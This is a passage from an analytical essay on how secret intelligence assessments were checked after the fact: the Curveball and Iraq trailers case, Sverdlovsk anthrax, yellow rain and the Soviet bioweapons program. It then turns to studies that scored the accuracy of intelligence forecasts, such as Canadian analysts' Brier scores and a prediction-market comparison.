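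Because the agencies published their reasoning, outsiders could criticize it immediately. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, objected that the agencies had found no biological agent and had reached their conclusion by eliminating other explanations, a method it called controversial "under any circumstances". But its staff could not have known that government experts had already examined the trailers and disagreed with the agencies' conclusion.

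Warrick's *Bush's WMD claim belied report*, published in the *Washington Post* on April 12, 2006, revealed that the DIA had sent a team of nine American and British civilian scientists and engineers to Baghdad. They concluded unanimously that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons, and they sent a three-page field report to Washington on May 27, 2003, a day before the CIA and DIA published their paper. On May 29, President Bush announced, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction." The team's 122-page final report followed about three weeks later. Officials classified both reports as secret and shelved them, and for nearly a year the administration and the agencies kept publicly asserting that the trailers were weapons plants.

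The White House replied on the day the story appeared, in *The Washington Post's Reckless Reporting On WMD Claims* (2006). The White House argued that the field report was only a "preliminary finding" and that the president had relied on the joint judgement of the CIA and DIA. It quoted an unnamed intelligence official who said that agencies do not change a coordinated report because of a field report. This is a fair defense of what happened on May 28, since Warrick notes that two teams of military experts had looked at the trailers earlier and thought they were weapons laboratories. But the agencies also had the final report in the months that followed, and the defense is a poor one for that period. A DIA spokesman told Warrick that nobody had suppressed the findings and that the official weapons search in Iraq had used them.

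The American Spectator's *Talking Trailer Trash*, an opinion piece, objected that much of the *Post*'s story had been public for nearly three years. Even so, the government had published the assessment that supported its case and kept the contrary one secret, whether or not this was planned. A rule that released only finished, agreed papers would also have kept the contrary assessment secret while allowing the supportive one to be published.

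### What the reviews added

CIA analysts were among the first to establish that Curveball had lied. In the summer of 2003, several of them went to Iraq, where the people he had named as designers of the mobile plants said they had never heard of him. The analysts learned from his former supervisors that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret program began. A relative said he had been abroad for much of the next four years. By the end of October, the analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group, the official team searching for weapons, that Curveball's reports were "all false".

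The CIA's managers took another seven months to agree. In January 2004 the agency obtained travel records showing that Curveball had been outside Iraq when the supposed accident happened, which convinced most of the analysts. Some told the commission that their managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and the rest of the government. According to the CIA's inspector general, senior managers wanted the search to finish first and hoped to question Curveball themselves. The BND finally allowed this in March 2004, and Curveball could not explain the images of the wall that CIA officers showed him. The agency withdrew his reports in May, 19 months after the estimate.

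The first large public review, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), appeared on July 9, 2004, 21 months after the estimate. The committee compared the estimate with the secret reports behind it. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) quotes its central finding that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" that material. According to the conclusions in OnTheIssues' *The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004), the committee also found that the claim "Baghdad has biological weapons" went beyond what the agencies knew and that the estimate did not explain the uncertainty.

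A reviewer can make this kind of check without knowing whether the assessment was true. Even if troops had later found a biological weapon in Iraq, the analysts would still have claimed more than their evidence supported. But the reviewer needs the underlying reports, because someone who read only the estimate would have seen "multiple sensitive sources" and had no reason to suspect that nearly everything came from one man.

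The Iraq Survey Group reported its findings from Iraq in September 2004, almost two years after the estimate. According to its *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004), investigators identified nearly ninety people possibly connected to the program or the sites involved, and questioned more than sixty. All of those questioned denied that the program had existed. The investigators also visited the places where Curveball said the plants had operated. They went to one site six times and found that two-meter-high walls, dating from 1997 or earlier, blocked the entrances he had described. The building itself was continuous sheet metal with no sign of the doors. At another site, the doorways were too low for trailers of the size he had reported.

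The investigators wrote that they were "unable to confirm" that the program had existed, which is weaker than proving that it had not. Some of the people they interviewed were evasive. Looters had destroyed one site before the team could examine it, and workers at another were too new to know its history. The case against Curveball's claims was strongest where he had given the most specific details, such as a door, a date or an accident. The investigators were much firmer about the trailers, judging that Iraq had "almost certainly designed and built" them only to make hydrogen.

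The Silberman-Robb commission reported on March 31, 2005, two and a half years after the estimate. The Senate committee and the Survey Group had already shown that the estimate was wrong and poorly supported. The commission's long account of Curveball, the estimate's main source, revealed how many people had doubted him and how their warnings had failed to reach Powell. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* judged that the commission added little to the two earlier inquiries except some details, including this account, which understates the account's importance.

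The commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, which was the more controversial subject. It found no evidence that they had pressured analysts, although three Democratic senators had said in a supplement to the Senate report that they had. Some pressure may have been less direct. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that there had been no direct or indirect pressure, but also that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the prevailing view on Iraq's nuclear program.

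In September 2006, nearly four years after the estimate, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the prewar judgements with what investigators had found since. In February 2011, an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi told the *Guardian* that he was Curveball and had invented the mobile plants to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA had guessed in 2004 that he wanted permanent asylum. His confession may have settled the matter for anyone who still believed him, but it added little to the evidence because he was a known liar and investigators already had the travel records and the walls.

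### "It works"

The commission's report also needed checking. On page 98 it reprinted the memorandum that McLaughlin's assistant had written on December 20, 2002, after the argument over Curveball. The memorandum gave five reasons for believing Curveball, including "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)", which the commission quoted without comment.

Taken literally, the sentence means that American contractors built one of Curveball's plants and that it ran. That would have been good evidence that he understood the engineering, but not that Iraq had built anything. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons at the University of Maryland, noticed the sentence and in June 2006 published a paper asking what it referred to. He asked which laboratory was involved and whether anyone had built a physical mock-up or only run a computer simulation.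 The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* explains that he also asked whether the contractors had gone on to produce an actual biological agent. His other clue was a statement given to two journalists in April 2005, in which McLaughlin had written that "an independent laboratory" had assessed Curveball's processes as "workable engineering designs".

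By August, Leitenberg believed that senior officials had used the phrase "it works" carelessly and were referring only to drawings. According to *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006), graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn pictures of the plants for the CIA. Apparently nobody built a mock-up or produced an agent, or even a harmless substitute. No laboratory seems to have tested anything, although there may have been laboratories where the artists worked.

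He also reported that CIA staff and the contractor had decided what equipment such a vehicle would need, and the artists drew that. Most people had assumed that the artists worked from detailed descriptions by Curveball. If he is right, the agency commissioned drawings of a plant it had imagined and then counted them as confirmation of its source. The drawings went into one of the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence papers that the president receives each morning. Powell showed them to the Security Council, and the CIA and DIA used them again in their paper on the trailers.

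Leitenberg hedged most of this with "apparently" and "appears", and he named no source for the Battelle story, so readers have to take some of it on trust. He also found that another contractor had begun building a real vehicle in Maryland in September 2001, also for the CIA. It was a mock-up, almost certainly meant for training special forces who might have to capture such a plant. He could not rule out that CIA officials had drawn some reassurance from it. He overstated the case when he called the drawings "all the 'evidence'" that the government had for Powell's claim, because the government also had about a hundred reports from Curveball, which turned out to be worthless.

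Leitenberg's main conclusion still seems more likely than a working replica. A replica would have involved engineers and test records, and officials who later had good reason to defend their belief in Curveball would probably have mentioned it. Leitenberg could pursue the question because the commission had printed the sentence word for word. The commission's members had full access to the government's files on Iraq's weapons, but they either missed the problem or didn't think it worth a comment.

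### Exposure without a schedule

No release schedule helped to expose any of this. Investigators went to Iraq and measured doorways. A Senate committee and a presidential commission obtained the secret files, and people who knew about the technical team's mission talked to a reporter. Leitenberg then read what the commission had published. Except for Curveball's confession, which came later, all of this happened within four years of the estimate.

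Scheduled release would probably also have revealed less. Critics who received the estimate after 25 years could see that the word "has" was wrong. To find out why, they would need cables and emails about a human source, the kind of information agencies can keep secret the longest. Some of the most important warnings were given over lunch or on the telephone, and the doubts put in writing were milder. The commission's staff could ask the people involved about these conversations two years later, and even then the accounts conflicted. A historian in 2027 will have fewer people to ask.

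A much shorter embargo might have done more. If the December 2000 report had been released after two years, the public would have read, a few weeks before Powell spoke, that the agencies had a "single source" and could not confirm his claims. That could have prompted awkward questions about why the agencies had since become certain. But they were still relying on Curveball and had promised the BND to protect him, so they would almost certainly have asked for an exemption, with some justification.

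Advocates of scheduled disclosure can reasonably reply that such reviews happen only after a war or a scandal. Investigators could search Iraq only because the United States had occupied it, and the president appointed a commission only after the search had found no weapons. He also set its terms, and it did not examine how his administration had used the intelligence. A disclosure deadline takes effect without a war or scandal, and it applies equally to assessments that nobody has thought to question, which are presumably the great majority.

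Libya is an example of how much can stay hidden otherwise. From the early 1990s, most American analysts judged that Libya was pursuing at least small-scale research on biological weapons. In December 2003, its government agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and let outsiders verify this. The Arms Control Association reported that the Silberman-Robb commission, which reviewed Libya as well as Iraq, offered no evidence of a biological program and conceded that there might never have been one. The commission's spokesman acknowledged a "discrepancy" between Libya's declarations and the earlier American judgements but said the specifics remained classified.

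## What have opened records shown about other biological weapons assessments?

The Libyan details stayed classified, but governments have opened many Cold War records on three disputes about the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies were mostly right about a deadly anthrax outbreak in 1979. They were probably wrong about toxin attacks in Southeast Asia, and they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program.

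### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials later reported 66 deaths, while witnesses put the number at about 105. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

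The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, posted 32 documents about the outbreak and related Soviet programs in November 2001. American agencies had released nearly all of them under the Freedom of Information Act. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarizes each one. The earliest, a CIA report of October 15, 1979, passed on an émigré's rumor that an accident at a biological warfare institute had killed 40 to 60 people. The CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame an illegal store of biological agents. Analysts then rechecked satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

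By mid-March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's secret *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, they blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military site and saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active biological warfare program. They reasoned partly that so many victims implied more agent than vaccine work or other peaceful research would need. The State Department dissented, agreeing that biological warfare stocks had been involved but seeing inadequate evidence that the site was currently producing weapons.

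The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Reagan administration publicly rejected that explanation and cited the outbreak as evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a report claiming that an accident had released as much as 10 kilograms of anthrax spores.

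Some outside scientists doubted the American account. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, agency analysts believed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten meat from infected cattle. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, the form people get from eating infected meat, so he distrusted the agency's sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk also reported seeing nothing unusual. In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the tainted-meat explanation at meetings in the United States, and he called it "completely plausible". He told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it.

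Meselson's own fieldwork later provided much of the evidence that he had been wrong. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in the region in 1979, became president of Russia and told President Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in August 1993. The team examined autopsy slides that clearly showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and his colleagues, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

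The agencies had therefore been right about the main point, but part of their reasoning was probably wrong. Scientists rediscovered research from the 1950s indicating that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling spores, so the analysts had not needed infected meat to explain the late deaths. The amount of anthrax released is still disputed. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, while American weapons specialists insisted that it was pounds. The DIA's upper figure of 10 kilograms is ten thousand times Meselson's upper estimate. If he is right, the argument from quantity in the March 1980 assessment was mistaken, even though Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet program, later confirmed that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

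If "high probability" meant 85%, the assessment's squared error is 0.02 if its claim was true and 0.72 if it was false. It is hard to tell which, because the claim was that this site "still" had an active program in March 1980. The Soviets had to stop producing anthrax there after the accident and set up a replacement plant in Kazakhstan, so the answer depends on when production stopped and whether any remaining research counts. The State Department's dissent was about whether the evidence was adequate, so no later discovery can refute it. By October 1981 the agencies' own working group was calling an active program at the site only "possible", one of the words Kent reserved for cases where the writer can't give odds.

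The published version of the March 1980 assessment has two short gaps in the sentence on who supplied the information and who supported it, so readers cannot check whether the sources were independent. Other redactions are harder to justify. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, describes an open meeting that the *Washington Post* had covered that morning. The CIA released it in January 2013, almost 25 years later, with parts still blacked out.

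### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that samples from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons made by molds. He and his successor, George Shultz, later listed some 400 alleged attacks by Soviet-backed forces, mostly in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces in Laos. They described aircraft spraying a yellow, rain-like substance and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots.

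The secret assessment closely matched the public one. The agencies judged in a Special National Intelligence Estimate of February 1982 that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and supplied them to Lao and Vietnamese forces, and that thousands of people had died.

Haig's physical evidence was a single test on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The Los Angeles Times' *Proof Doubted on Charge of Germ Warfare by Vietnam* (1987) reports what three researchers, including Meselson, found in newly released files. An Army intelligence scientist had protested that publishing the result would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed it. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, overruled her and sent the finding to Haig for his speech.

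Later tests mostly failed to confirm the U.S. government's evidence for yellow rain attacks. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that essentially all the positive results the government relied on came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine, plus environmental samples | Nearly 40% of the blood and urine positive |
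| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | None positive |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | None positive |
| Swedish defense laboratory | About 50 | None positive |

French defense scientists found no toxins either. The laboratories did not all test the same material, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between samples. But the Army and Porton Down both tested portions of the yellow sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million. Neither found any toxins, though their methods should have detected a few parts per million. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins, so it could easily have contaminated its samples. A Rutgers University chemist also reported toxins in a sample from ABC News. That result is harder to dismiss, though the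 toxins could have come from mold, which is common in the region.

Another problem with the blood results is that most of the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. When Army researchers injected monkeys with one of these toxins, the breakdown product they were looking for disappeared so fast that a blood test was useful for only about six hours.

People who had not been near an attack should have tested negative, but the two main histories of the affair disagree on whether they did. Meselson and Robinson cite an Army intelligence report from April 1987 that lists 146 such people, 24 of them positive. Katz and Singer write in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007) that laboratories analyzed samples from 146 alleged victims, 26 of them positive, and that every control was negative. Somebody may have mislabeled one group, since both accounts give the number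 146, but the match may be a coincidence. If both groups were real, 16% of the controls and 18% of the alleged victims tested positive, which would make the test nearly worthless as evidence of an attack. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the investigation's samples no longer exist.

The yellow spots turned out to have a natural explanation. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials admitted this in November, but said the Soviets had added pollen so that the toxin would lodge in people's lungs. An Army intelligence analyst called it a "very clever mixture". Then Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found that no two spots had the same mix, even on one leaf, which would be very unlikely if the spots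 had come from a factory.

Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognized the description as bee feces. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to see easily, so people on the ground could have blamed an aircraft. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks identified bee feces as the poison. Chinese scientists had investigated the same phenomenon in 1976, after villagers in Jiangsu province feared that aircraft were spraying them. They published the explanation in a Chinese journal in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

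The American government had also sent its own team to Thailand in November 1983 to check the witnesses' stories. One man had claimed to have seen attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in a distant jungle, he said other people had told him about them. A former resistance leader had seen no attacks in the eight years he lived on the mountain where most of those in Laos supposedly happened. In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that the information on the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never publicly acknowledged this. Meselson and Robinson learned of it from telegrams that officials began releasing to researchers in 1986.

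Britain took years to publish its results. Meselson visited Porton Down in November 1984 and recorded in *Visit to Porton* (1984) that its staff had noticed the pollen in January 1982 and believed the samples were honeybee feces. In March 1983, a defense minister told Parliament that the government was "not yet in a position to make a statement" (Hansard, 1983). Porton finished its reported tests in September 1984, but another defense minister would not name a date in February 1985 (Hansard, 1985). In May 1986, the government disclosed that the tests had "yielded negative results" (Hansard, 1986). The minister added that this was not necessarily incompatible with positive findings from different samples, but did not mention that Porton had also failed to find toxins in Minnesota's strongest sample.

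### The defense of the original claim

Katz and Singer studied 8,529 pages that the DIA had released, interviewed 48 people, and concluded that "lethal chemical or toxin compounds were used", but they could not identify the substance, the people responsible or their intent. They divided the evidence into twelve blocks, rated each for reliability, and rated ten of them for how well they fitted three explanations. They then converted the two ratings into scores out of ten. Deliberate attack averaged 7.6, a natural event 5.4, and fabrication 3.

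Their best argument is that bees cannot account for everything. They counted 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where bees are not known to produce such showers. About a quarter of all reported attacks did not involve aircraft. From 1979 to 1982, more than 60% of refugees' reports were consistent with other intelligence, including known battles and flight paths. But Hmong villages were under attack, and refugees' reports would fit the flight paths just as well if aircraft had dropped explosives, smoke or tear gas.

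The two sides also disagree about which interviews to trust. Katz and Singer prefer those from before 1983, because they think refugees later learned that claiming to be a victim brought benefits. Meselson and Robinson prefer the later ones, because only the 1983 field team systematically cross-examined witnesses. Earlier interviewers used interpreters who picked out refugees claiming to have seen an attack, and started their questionnaire by asking about the person's health "prior to this incident". These flaws seem worse than a possible incentive to claim harm, which good cross-examination can partly expose.

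The point system doesn't add much. Several of the blocks, including the attack data, the medical complaints and the Hmong interviews, depend heavily on the same refugees, much as the hundred reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories depended on one engineer. The hypotheses leave out contamination in the Minnesota laboratory, and no block covers missing evidence, such as the chemical shells and rockets that nobody recovered. Katz and Singer tested their method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, and it picked the right answer each time, but they already knew the accepted answer for Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton quote a Russian general who scored three explanations of that outbreak by computer and found that sabotage intended to discredit his institute scored highest. To their credit, Katz and Singer print their ratings so that critics can substitute their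 own, and admit that researchers' biases could greatly affect the result.

Both accounts come from people with some stake in the matter. Meselson had spent years arguing against the allegation, and Katz was a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office. There is very strong evidence that the yellow spots came from bees, and weak evidence for toxins. Someone may have used another chemical weapon somewhere in the three countries, but a claim that names no substance and no culprit is much weaker than the one Haig announced.

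### The size of the Soviet program

American officials missed much of the Soviet biological weapons program while they were accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that it probably never made into weapons. The DIA's public 1986 report correctly claimed that Soviet work went far beyond anything defensive and was rapidly incorporating new biotechnology, but Wampler and Blanton judge that such accusations "understated the problem".

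The agencies learned this mainly from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik had directed a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that developed biological weapons. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes how he defected to Britain in 1989 and began to reveal details. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, came later. A September 1992 memorandum in the State Department's files, based on accounts from former participants, describes how the Soviets had used genetic engineering since the early 1970s to make agents more effective and had moved the research into civilian institutes. Analysts who watched only military sites such as Compound 19 would have missed most of this work.

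The 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk led the Soviets to build a much larger replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Analysts had correctly blamed the accident on a weapons site, but the United States learned the full extent of the new plant only after Kazakhstan became independent and let an American team visit in 1995.

Pasechnik and Curveball were both foreign scientists with secret knowledge of a weapons program, and each man's story would have been difficult to check when he first told it. Other evidence later supported Pasechnik's account but not Curveball's. Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet program had existed, and visitors could inspect Stepnogorsk. Hoffman (2010), a journalist, also published internal papers from the last years of the Cold War in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the program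 while the United States and Britain protested.

It is difficult to measure how far off the American estimates were. A 72-page DIA study, *Biological Warfare Capabilities – Warsaw Pact*, would be an obvious one to check because it was finished in March 1990, only months after Pasechnik defected, but the released copy is heavily redacted.

### Documents without outside evidence

In five months, the analysts assessing Sverdlovsk went from too little evidence to "high probability". They had found new evidence in images and intercepts, and their main conclusion was correct. If the agencies had opened their whole file in 1988, readers would also have seen that the sources were mostly secondhand and that the State Department had dissented. Many critics would probably have called it the same mistake as the Iraq assessment, which hardened in much the same way. Meselson saw intelligence reports that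 the public could not, and he still misjudged the case until he could examine the slides and map the victims.

The yellow rain files would have been more useful because they contained evidence against the official claim. Anyone who read the Army scientist's protest, the negative tests and the field team's cables could see that Haig and Shultz had overstated their case, even without knowing what the yellow spots were. A rule that released only documents would not have helped Nowicke, because outside scientists needed leaves and bark to identify the spots, and they got these from American, Australian and Canadian researchers.

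American documents alone could have revealed almost nothing about the size of the Soviet program. Critics can search a file for claims that go beyond its evidence, but they can't use it to find a factory in Kazakhstan that the analysts had never heard of. Learning the program's size took defectors and then the collapse of the Soviet Union, neither of which a disclosure rule can schedule. The collapse also made it possible to settle what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

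Most of the facts emerged before a 25-year embargo would have ended. The March 1980 assessment would have been due for release at the end of 2005, eleven years after Meselson's team published its map. A historian who waited for the scheduled release could have compared the assessment with the facts immediately. But these cases probably make scheduled release look better than it is, since historians write about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain partly because the truth came out. There may be many secret assessments of other laboratories and outbreaks that nobody will ever be able to check.

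### Selective release

Officials published the evidence for toxin attacks much faster than the evidence against them.

| Finding | When officials had it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins in one leaf and stem from Cambodia | August 1981 | September 1981 |
| Pollen in the yellow samples | January 1982 | November 1982 |
| Negative tests at Porton Down | By September 1984 | May 1986 |
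| The field team's doubts about witnesses | From January 1984 | 1986–87 |

The Army gave a Senate committee its count of 251 negative samples in 1992, more than ten years after Haig's speech.

Delays like these can mislead people even if every published result is genuine. Suppose a test wrongly detects toxin in 3% of clean samples, and a laboratory tests 100 clean samples. The chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. If the government publishes only positive results, the public will almost certainly hear that a laboratory found toxin, even if nobody used it. Readers also need to know how many tests the laboratory ran, which they can't work out from the positive results alone.

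The Soviet government also released evidence selectively. Its scientists brought examples of autopsy data to the American meetings in 1988, and the data seemed consistent with tainted meat as the cause. The slides that pointed to inhaled spores did not reach Meselson's team until 1992.

Researchers who request files can also end up with a biased selection, because each agency keeps its own papers. Meselson and Robinson's case against the witnesses relies heavily on the field team's telegrams. Katz and Singer's enormous archive came mainly from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, whose judgement they were trying to check. The center had run the blood-testing program and defended the toxin claim against the bee theory.

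## How accurate do confidential forecasts prove when someone scores them?

Famous failures are poor evidence of how often intelligence agencies are wrong. Commissions investigate disasters and historians request files on controversies, while most of the assessments that turned out right stay unread in the archive. If an agency makes 1,000 judgements with 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, 100 of them will be wrong. Someone who read only the inquiries into those 100 would think the agency was always wrong and overconfident.

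Inquiries into failures can also mislead people about causes. The commission on Iraq criticized analysts for relying on one source. A single failure can't show whether that habit leads to errors, because a researcher would also need to know how often analysts relied on one source and were right. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) found that many American intelligence officials nevertheless preferred critical reviews to measurement. They warn that experts in other complex fields who relied only on such reviews often drew the wrong lessons.

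The alternative is to score a whole set of forecasts, including those nobody complained about. Agencies seldom do this. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that analysts rarely use numbers, their agencies don't routinely record what happened afterwards, and some officials may fear the results of scoring. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) adds that agencies adopted their standards of good analysis largely because respected insiders endorsed them, without testing whether they work.

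### Canadian forecasts scored from the inside

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior government officials. Unusually, 15 analysts there put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and managers reviewed the numbers. One analyst, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

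The reports, written between March 2005 and December 2011, contained thousands of judgements, but fewer than half could be scored.

| Judgements | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on some other event | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those left after removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

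The average Brier score was 0.074, which is very good. Using the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.24. The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. About 90 were on the wrong side, and a hostile committee could cite those against them.

When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, would have cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this adjustment.

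The Canadian results are very different from those of Friedman's survey, in which national security officials were overconfident. Unlike people answering a quick survey, the Canadians wrote about regions they specialized in, consulted colleagues, and had to defend their forecasts to their managers. Any of these differences could explain the better results, and the Canadian questions may also have been easier.

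The exclusions probably did not make the analysts look much more accurate than they were. Including the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes raises the average score to 0.090, and counting vague words such as "could" as 50% raises it to 0.097. A more serious limit is that Mandel and Barnes scored only forecasts, leaving out the 40% of judgements that were conditional or explained past or ongoing events. "Iraq has biological weapons" is a claim about the present, so it would presumably have been left out. Analysts who are good at predicting elections and wars may be much worse at judging what is inside a closed building.

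The division also removed the numerical probabilities from its finished reports. If Canada released only those reports, critics would not see the probabilities, so a disclosure rule would have to cover the internal versions as well.

### Turning words into numbers

Most agencies have no such numbers to release. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) introduces a way to score forecasts expressed in words instead. The researchers list every event that a document forecasts. Several experienced readers then write down the probability they think the document implies for each event, regardless of their own views. Other people, who have not seen the document, investigate whether each event happened. The researchers average the readers' probabilities and score them like any other forecast.

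They tried this on 14 documents. Twelve came from Stratfor and Jane's, two private publishers of political and military analysis. The other two were the declassified key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates on terrorism (2006) and Iraq's stability (2007). The documents contained 237 forecasts, and the researchers could establish the outcome of 187.

The calibration was fairly good, with an average gap of 11 points between the implied probabilities and how often the events happened. Of 51 events that the documents seemed to rate about 90% likely, 41 happened. But the average distance between the implied probability and the outcome was 0.356, and for the Iraq estimate it was 0.486, barely better than the 0.5 from always answering 50%. Lehner and colleagues consider this second measure unfair because authors leave out the easy predictions and mostly mention events they expect to happen.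 That seems right, but it also means that published reports can't be used to measure how well their authors tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Some of the outcomes were also uncertain. Two people checking the same event disagreed 21% of the time. The Iraq estimate implied that outside countries would not be "a major driver" of violence there, which readers took to mean a probability of about 83%. One checker thought the claim had proved wrong and the other couldn't tell, so the researchers counted it as wrong. They estimated that errors in judging outcomes had little effect on the overall results.

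Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, rewrote vague passages as precise questions. The real reports were secret, so they invented an example in which analysts "cannot rule out that Group 1 elements might seek to confront Group 2's militia". No outcome could prove this sentence wrong, because "cannot rule out" fits any probability above zero, "elements" could be two men, "seek to confront" could describe an angry speech, and there is no deadline.

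Using Stastny and Lehner's definitions, the analysts could have written, "There is a 30% chance that, before January 1, 2014, fighting between Group 1 and Group 2 will kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side." (The 30% is made up.) The forecast scores 0.49 if such fighting breaks out and 0.09 if it doesn't. The drawback of this precision is that a week with 90 deaths counts as peace, although an analyst who wrote the vague sentence might reasonably claim to have predicted it.

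### Intelligence reports against a secret prediction market

Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 secret reports, written between October 2012 and May 2014 by some of the American agencies' leading experts. They rewrote 71 of the questions precisely and left 28 closer to the reports' language. They posted all 99 on a prediction market that only intelligence staff could use. Participants bought and sold shares in outcomes with points instead of money, and the share price served as the market's probability. Five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market read the reports and recorded the probabilities they implied.

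The reports were off by 0.416 on average and the market by 0.302. Market participants had newer information, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was smallest for the oldest reports, so newer information probably does not explain its lead.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and disputed the conclusion. The five readers had also recorded their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and Mandel compared all of these with the market.

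| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own opinion after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own opinion before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |

Five analysts working alone did about as well as the market, so its success may not have come from the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also thinks the readers' own opinions contaminated their interpretations, since the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.52. But even impartial readers would produce some correlation, because a sensible reader and a sensible report should both give higher probabilities to more likely events.

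The readers were experienced analysts, and their disagreements with each other are harder to excuse. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, or about a quarter, their interpretations of what the country's best experts had predicted in the same report differed by 50 points or more.

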